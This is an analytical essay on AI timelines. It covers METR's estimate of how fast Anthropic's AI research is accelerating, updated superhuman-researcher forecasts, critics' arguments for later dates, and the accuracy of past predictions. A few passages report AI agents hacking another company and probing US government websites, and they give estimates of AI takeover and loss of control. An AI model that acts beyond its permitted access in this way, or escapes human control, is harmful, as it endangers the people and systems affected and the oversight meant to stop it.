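While people do all the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling A also doubles L, because the same chips can then do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of L gives

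g = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

For example, if λ is 0.5, doubling the labour makes research 1.41 times as fast (2^0.5). If β is 0.3, doubling A makes the next doubling 1.23 times as hard (2^0.3), so that doubling takes 87% as long as the one before (1.23/1.41). The one after that takes 76% as long as the first. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. Physical limits would end the process long before that, though not necessarily before superintelligence. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

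So a fairly small change in an exponent separates an explosion from a slowdown, and both exponents are hard to measure. The equation above also leaves out the growing supply of chips, which speeds up research in either case, and the period in which people and AI share the work, as they did at Anthropic when METR visited. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

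### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training, computing power, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

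METR measured the pace using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this, the interviews and other internal data, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

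The 1.9 estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right.

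Benjamin Todd had raised a similar doubt in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well on benchmarks. He suggested that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been behind on the index and caught up, or that it might have increased its training compute by an amount it could not keep repeating. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It has not ruled out that Anthropic was catching up, and it lists an unusually low growth rate in Anthropic's early years among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

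Much of the evidence for a sustained acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's technical report on a released model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A single jump would bring later forecast dates forward by a fixed amount, while a lasting change of pace would bring them forward by more every year.

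### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, but METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. METR found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power serious enough to stop progress over the following twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

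Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public and let METR disclose that there were redactions. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might not have resolved that uncertainty, but other researchers could have proposed their own interpretations.

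Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

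Anthropic had already published a lower estimate in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same document, Anthropic said the factor could plausibly exceed two, although it considered its central estimate, just below two, more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

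Whether the factor is slightly below or above two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which Anthropic meets when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company told prospective shareholders that it might meet this threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, thinks it already has, though she did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

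### How productive the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of AI development, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more.

A model's capability depends on its software multiplied by the computing power used to train it, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

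Better software in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally (λ = 0.5 in the equation above), the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each. With computing power fixed, speeding up research 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need ever more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is that after several months of this they would need about 10 times as much labour.

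Anthropic's employees gave nearly the same number in informal polls. Those with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Cotra is surprised by how closely the numbers agree, but Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't translate into an equal gain for the whole company. METR (2026) also says that surveys tend to show larger gains from AI than experiments do, and cites a case where people overestimated the effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

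A factor of 12 is also hard to reconcile with the statement that AI mostly assists. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, people could be 12 times as productive only if their remaining work, including checking the AI's output, took no more than a twelfth of the time the whole job used to take. That may be true for an engineer who writes code all day, but it seems much less likely for someone who spends the afternoon deciding which experiment to run next.

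Estimates from earlier in the year are far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. By Cotra's method, 1.6 times the labour would make software improve about 1.26 times as fast and overall progress about 1.13 times as fast. Kwa (2026) argued for a larger speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with him. Even from his figure, labour productivity would have had to rise roughly fivefold by October to reach Cotra's 10. Either AI's usefulness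 to researchers grew extraordinarily fast in those months, or some of the acceleration has another cause.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast more visibly than any other group after METR's report. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher that August. A few months after it was published, the blogger titotal criticised the model behind it. In some of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. He objected that neither past data nor a good argument supported this curve, which produced early dates almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start.

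In December 2025 the group published a new model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, and finally drives its own progress once it can do all the research. In every stage, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The new dates were later than the group's previous ones, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By April 2026 Lifland had moved his median for the automated coder from mid-2032 to mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

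On 10 November the group reversed most of the delay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group says METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

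Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and if AI supplies 80% of the excess, its contribution gives

1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72

The match with the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report is a coincidence, because that figure covers acceleration from all causes. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the true pace is 1.3, which is METR's low case, and 2.6 if it is 3. It gives 1.32 if the pace is 1.4, the figure METR gets from all developers' models.

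An AI contribution of 1.7 would mean that AI development is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It would also be a serious failure of the group's own model, because even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

### Extending the new pace

Because the model had done so badly, the group also tried several simpler methods. The table lists each method's predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher.

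| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports | The productivity gains that employees report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's published shares of research tasks at each level of automation keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
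| Gain per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index speeds up software research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software improvements alone can sustain the loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's 1.7 count | February 2027 |

All six dates fall within about a year and a half, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use data from the same company over the same short period. If Anthropic's recent pace is temporary, or its employees have exaggerated, several of the dates will be wrong together. Most of the simple methods also leave out any extra speed from further automation, so their dates would be too late if that effect is large.

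The gain-per-point method puts full automation in December if employees' reports of their productivity are accurate, and in July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until twelve months ago. The less AI helped a year ago, the faster its contribution must have grown to reach its current level, and the sooner an extrapolation reaches full automation. So someone who doubts the early reports of high productivity but accepts METR's current figure should expect an earlier date.

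The earliest date needs the most caution. The group ran its existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. These runs are unusual in that AI typically already has the research taste of a median researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs had been accelerating less steeply.

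This filtering treats METR's estimate as a fact, although METR does not. Suppose someone fully trusted the August model, which gave a speed-up that large a 4% chance, and thought METR was five times as likely to report this estimate if the speed-up was real as if it was not. Their probability would rise only to about 17% (0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96)). The group was right to trust its model much less than that, and it has looked for the mistakes that led it to expect so little speed-up. But a model that needs such corrections is a weak basis for a date as precise as February 2027.

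### Does faster progress on tests mean faster research?

The index behind METR's 1.9 figure mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check. This seems to matter, because Naam found that OpenAI's agents, judged by 80% reliability, improved far more slowly at the company's own research than on benchmarks. If the same is true at Anthropic, each new model helps researchers there less than its score suggests, and AI is speeding up its own development less than the index implies.

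METR lists this focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated how much a model's usefulness improved. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed the AI researcher Paul Christiano after the report, asked why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Revenue is a poor measure of research speed, particularly when a company keeps its best models to itself, but its slowing growth shows that faster research progress had not yet produced a matching acceleration in sales.

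Even with a strong feedback loop, Anthropic in October would still have been far from having a superhuman AI researcher. An assistant that makes a team much faster can still need people to choose the problem and notice when a result makes no sense. A superhuman AI researcher would have to make the most important contributions to training without human help, and McCandlish stressed that METR does not think AI can do that yet.

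### Forecasts after METR's report

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that two prominent reactions to METR's report were the AI Futures Project's new dates and a set of predictions by Christiano. Mowshowitz also reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Christiano's forecast is more striking because he is not known for dramatic dates. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made modern chatbots usable, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028, since superintelligence is the harder milestone. Christiano also puts the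 risk that AI takes over in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). That number is lower partly because a system able to overthrow a government might not try.

Beyond that year, Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years, and thinks another ten years of such progress is reasonably likely, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Judging by progress since 2018, he said, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that think much faster than the best people and outperform them at everything. He gave no probability for this outcome.

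In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues for a sudden acceleration mainly by analogy with mathematics. He expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics. AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October 2026 that he believes surpassed the previous decade's advances, and he asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. Companies have far more reason to automate machine learning than mathematics, and they invest accordingly. But as he acknowledges, machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, while testing whether a new training method works at full scale may require running it for weeks on a great many chips.

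## Why do some researchers expect a much later date?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has much the same evidence as Christiano and Kokotajlo, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) questioned him and Kokotajlo together in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance that AI will speed up AI research enormously within three years using a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, and this disagreement accounts for most of the gap between their dates.

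Other researchers expect a longer wait or decline to give a date. Some think present methods lack an essential ability, or that developers will run short of money, chips or data. Others accept that very capable AI may come soon but expect the world to take decades to use it. One group claims to have proved that nobody can feasibly make human-like AI by training on data. People may also choose to delay AI even if the technology is otherwise ready.

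### Something missing from current methods

Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who left Meta in late 2025 to found the company AMI Labs, also thinks it won't. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that this works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model" of physical laws and causes, so that it can predict the result of an action before taking it.

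LeCun did not change his mind after OpenAI agents hacked another company in July 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had merely done what people asked of them in a badly designed test environment. But his argument doesn't include a date. AMI has raised $1.03 billion and has given no definite timeline for its first world model, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

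The best reply is that AI may not need to understand the physical world to automate AI research, and could then find the missing methods itself. Kokotajlo expects that weaknesses such as needing far more data than a person does will then "melt away relatively quickly". This reply assumes the feedback loop that Erdil doubts. The results of 2026 fit LeCun's division of the world into predictable and unpredictable parts fairly well, since the largest gains were in code and mathematics. But they also suggest that the predictable part is bigger than it seemed. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859.

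Two of Erdil's predictions for 2027 would test LeCun's view: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. If a language model did both without a separate world model, LeCun's case would be much weaker. If AMI's systems did both first, LeCun would be right about the method, and AGI might arrive sooner.

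Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks reliability is what current AI lacks. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores don't establish. In a New Year interview with 아시아경제, *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"*, Marcus said AGI is possible but would require ideas that nobody has had yet, as well as combining neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit rules. He called short-term fears for jobs exaggerated, but expected AI to be replacing labour in earnest in twenty years.

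Marcus (2026) still holds this view. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, written in November, he concedes only that "there is an argument that things are improving", though perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions invested. OpenAI's research agents support his point, since they have become far better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

The mathematical proofs fit Marcus's argument less well. Anthropic has a version of the Riemann proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the model that helped produce it. A neural network working with a symbolic checker is close to the combination Marcus recommends. If this pairing qualifies, the change he calls for has already begun in fields where a computer can check the work, and his argument no longer implies a long wait there. It still has force elsewhere, though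 an agent that got 99 out of 100 unfamiliar office jobs right without any checking would be strong evidence against it.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is often quoted as saying that AGI is ten years away. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his standard was an agent that could replace an employee or intern, and he said the agents of the time "just don't work". One of their main defects was a lack of continual learning, meaning that they couldn't be relied on to remember something they had been told once.

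The defect comes from how a language model stores information. Training adjusts the model's permanent connections, while the text of a conversation goes into a temporary working memory. Patel compared the two for Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion connections trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The permanent connections hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text. The working memory uses about 320 kilobytes per token of conversation, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. So an agent can follow a document in its working memory very closely, but it loses what it learned when that memory is cleared, unless somebody saves the lesson.

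One reply is that agents can keep notes and reread them, and that developers release better-informed models every few months. These workarounds may be good enough for many jobs. Karpathy's ten-year estimate was a guess based on his fifteen years in the field. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he told Patel.

Karpathy's opinion of AI agents changed within three months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents wrote about 80% of it in December. He still warned that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the company in May 2026, so he now has an interest in the success of its models. In October 2026 he wrote that advanced AI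 could do in weeks what had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, but he gave no new date for AGI there.

The estimate of a decade is therefore best treated as his view in October 2025. Continual learning could still be an obstacle. We would know it had been overcome if an agent stayed in one job for six months and improved as a new employee does, without its developer retraining it.

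### Running short of money, chips and data

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from letting models use much more computing power each time they answer. A developer pays for training once, but this extra computing adds a cost at every use. Ord also finds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, improves models much less per unit of computing than the earlier stage of training on text. Because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable results, benchmarks are now a poorer guide to abilities they don't test.

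He suspects that the cost of running agents is growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If the cost of a task triples each time its length doubles, the cost of replacing an hour of human work rises by half with each doubling. Going from a 16-hour task to a working year takes seven doublings, which would make that hourly cost about 17 times as high (1.5⁷). An agent that started at a third of the human wage would end up costing nearly six times the wage. METR's time horizon would still show steady progress, because it doesn't measure cost. But the agent would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows at most five times the cost of human labour.

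*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing. Better algorithms multiply effective computing by about 3 a year and better hardware by about 1.4, for a combined factor of 4.2, or a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. In the years after 2020, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, ending the growth in spending would cut the pace to about 60% of its recent level (log 4.2 / log 10.7 = 0.61). A milestone ten years away at the old pace would then be more than sixteen years away. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and the factor of 3 might shrink if they stopped getting more of it.

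Money will probably become a limit in the early 2030s. Dividing 10.7 by 4.2 leaves growth of about 2.5 times a year, most of it from higher spending. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. At that rate, developing such a family of models would cost a trillion dollars in about five years, nearly 1% of the world's annual output. Investors would pay that only if AI was already earning enormous sums.

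Estimates of the physical limits point to about the same period. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. It expected electric power and chip production to be the tightest constraints. It also estimated that developers would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers can partly replace that text with data their models generate, most easily in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

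If AGI has not arrived by around 2030 and the inputs stop growing quickly then, it could come much later. This would help explain why some forecasts are so uneven. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave each forecaster's probabilities for when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Halstead left the same chance that it would come after January 2050, and Kokotajlo after April 2030, so the three dates span about forty years.

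Earlier announcements of a slowdown have been wrong. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, said the "age of scaling" was over, and *Is AI progress slowing down?* said it was premature to declare scaling dead. Todd found in October 2026 that the four sources of progress he had identified in 2025 were all still working: training on text, reinforcement learning, computing power used while answering, and the software that turns models into agents. This doesn't refute Ord, because his forecast starts in 2027. He will have been wrong if, in 2028, the best models are still improving at their recent rate and the cost of a task of fixed difficulty is still falling.

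### Capable AI may spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products from it, and getting people and firms to adopt them. Each step has its own delays. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little, and the large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to be cautious about adopting AI, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

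Amazon's warehouses are a recent case. The company bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 and now aims to automate 75% of its operations, according to *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025). The effort has taken more than a decade, even though Amazon is rich, has a clearly defined task, and fully controls its buildings.

The strongest reply is that AI could do much of the adapting itself. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories for electricity, but an AI able to do any remote job could learn a firm's existing systems and ask colleagues questions, as a new employee does. AI companies can also use a new model on the day they finish it. If the date depends on automating AI research, slow adoption by hospitals need not delay it.

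In October 2026 Karpathy described how unevenly the use of language models had spread. He estimated that about 6 billion people had barely used one, while around 20 million used the best ones professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. He wrote that most professionals saw "only a modest uplift", while a very small group saw progress become almost vertical. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of the wider economy, but it also shows that the frontier can move far ahead of everyone else.

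Slow adoption delays some milestones much more than others. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for example, counts as reached once it is feasible, even if it is not yet widely adopted. Slow adoption delays invention itself only where AI has to learn from real use, as self-driving cars did by driving more and more miles on public roads. Many skilled jobs may require this kind of learning, since much of what experienced workers know is not written down. Rapid adoption in a field with strict safety rules would be good evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, for example if most hospitals let AI diagnose patients without a doctor within five years.

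### A claimed proof that learning from data can't work

Nobody can say when AGI will arrive if the term is badly defined, though a narrower milestone avoids this problem. Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI thinks the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go but means less now that they are fairly general, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues make the more radical claim that they have proved no feasible process can produce human-like AI by learning from examples.

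*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) restates their argument in order to criticise it. The learner receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour, drawn from a distribution D. It has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

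Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that suit s, and n measures the size of the problem. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by a margin ε that doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time it tries. The claimed impossibility therefore applies even to a very low standard.

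The proof links this task to another that computer scientists consider intractable, meaning that the time needed grows too fast for any computer to keep up. That other task is to distinguish data that a short program could predict perfectly from data that no short program could predict better than chance. A fast learner of human behaviour could solve it quickly, because one could run the learner on the data and see whether it beat chance. Since no fast solution exists (on an assumption about computing that most experts accept but nobody has proved), van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learner can exist either.

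The main objection is that the proof allows D to be almost any distribution, including ones constructed to hide their pattern. Human behaviour is a particular, highly structured distribution, and a learning method may suit its patterns. People learn languages, for example, even though no method can quickly learn every possible code. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and account for the patterns a given learning method learns most easily. Intractability results also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't establish how hard one problem of fixed size is.

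The published objection shows that the theorem can't support a late date or the answer "never", though it leaves open whether human-like AI is possible. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a practical reading of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that written text is a small part of human behaviour, and the dispute would then return to what "human-like" means.

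### People may choose to slow down

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents probed US government websites. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. The pause was short, and by 19 November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public for the first time, which gives it another reason to keep growing.

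A much longer delay would probably require government action. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries agree to ban runaway feedback loops in AI research and verify that both comply, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, a much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor expect without any slowdown. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 is not its forecast for superintelligence.

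The group's actual forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns of this size. Including them can move the probability of an event from above 50% to below it, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. For example, a forecaster might give a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if governments impose strict limits. If she thinks such limits are 30% likely, her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

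The adjustment is harder in practice because governments are most likely to act when AI is advancing fastest or has just caused a disaster, so a slowdown lowers the probability of the earliest dates more than that of later ones. Forecasts can also influence whether governments act. Kokotajlo warns that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years. If governments slowed AI development in response and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, he could still have been right about the technology. The fair test of his August forecast is whether companies working at full speed still lack an automated coder in April 2030, which he gave only a 10% chance.

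Events could also disprove the expectation that a deliberate slowdown will delay AGI by years. If another serious incident leads only to a pause of a few weeks, and no government enforces a limit on training, the dates that assume full-speed development can be read as approximate forecasts. Erdil, whose own date is 2040, thinks it is still too early to pause.

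## How accurate have past forecasts been?

It is too early to check Erdil's date of 2040 or most other dates for AGI. But researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. The early forecasts were far too optimistic. Since about 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, though mostly on questions about what AI would do within a year or two.

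### The founders' forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", one of the most quoted early forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon expected people to go on working anyway. They would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as handling rough surroundings or serving customers face to face. So he was probably not forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to be cheaper than people as well as better. His economic forecast is more defensible in this context, but his technical claim was still badly wrong.

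Marvin Minsky, another founder, was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He may never have made his most famous forecast. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The reporter's mistakes on other subjects also cast doubt on the quote. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

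The mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his forecast for advanced AI. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

Other researchers were much more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. By 2022 the first two groups, about three-fifths of the respondents, had been proved wrong, while the third could still be right. Muehlhauser also finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs. The idea that researchers have promised human-level AI for seventy years is therefore based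 mainly on predictions made before about 1973.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong reduced each of 95 predictions made since 1950 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. By their count, 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which was more than for any similar interval but only about a third of the total. Predictions often differed from each other by fifty years.

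Predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient for researchers, because it makes their work seem relevant but probably won't embarrass them before they retire. Another theory held that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

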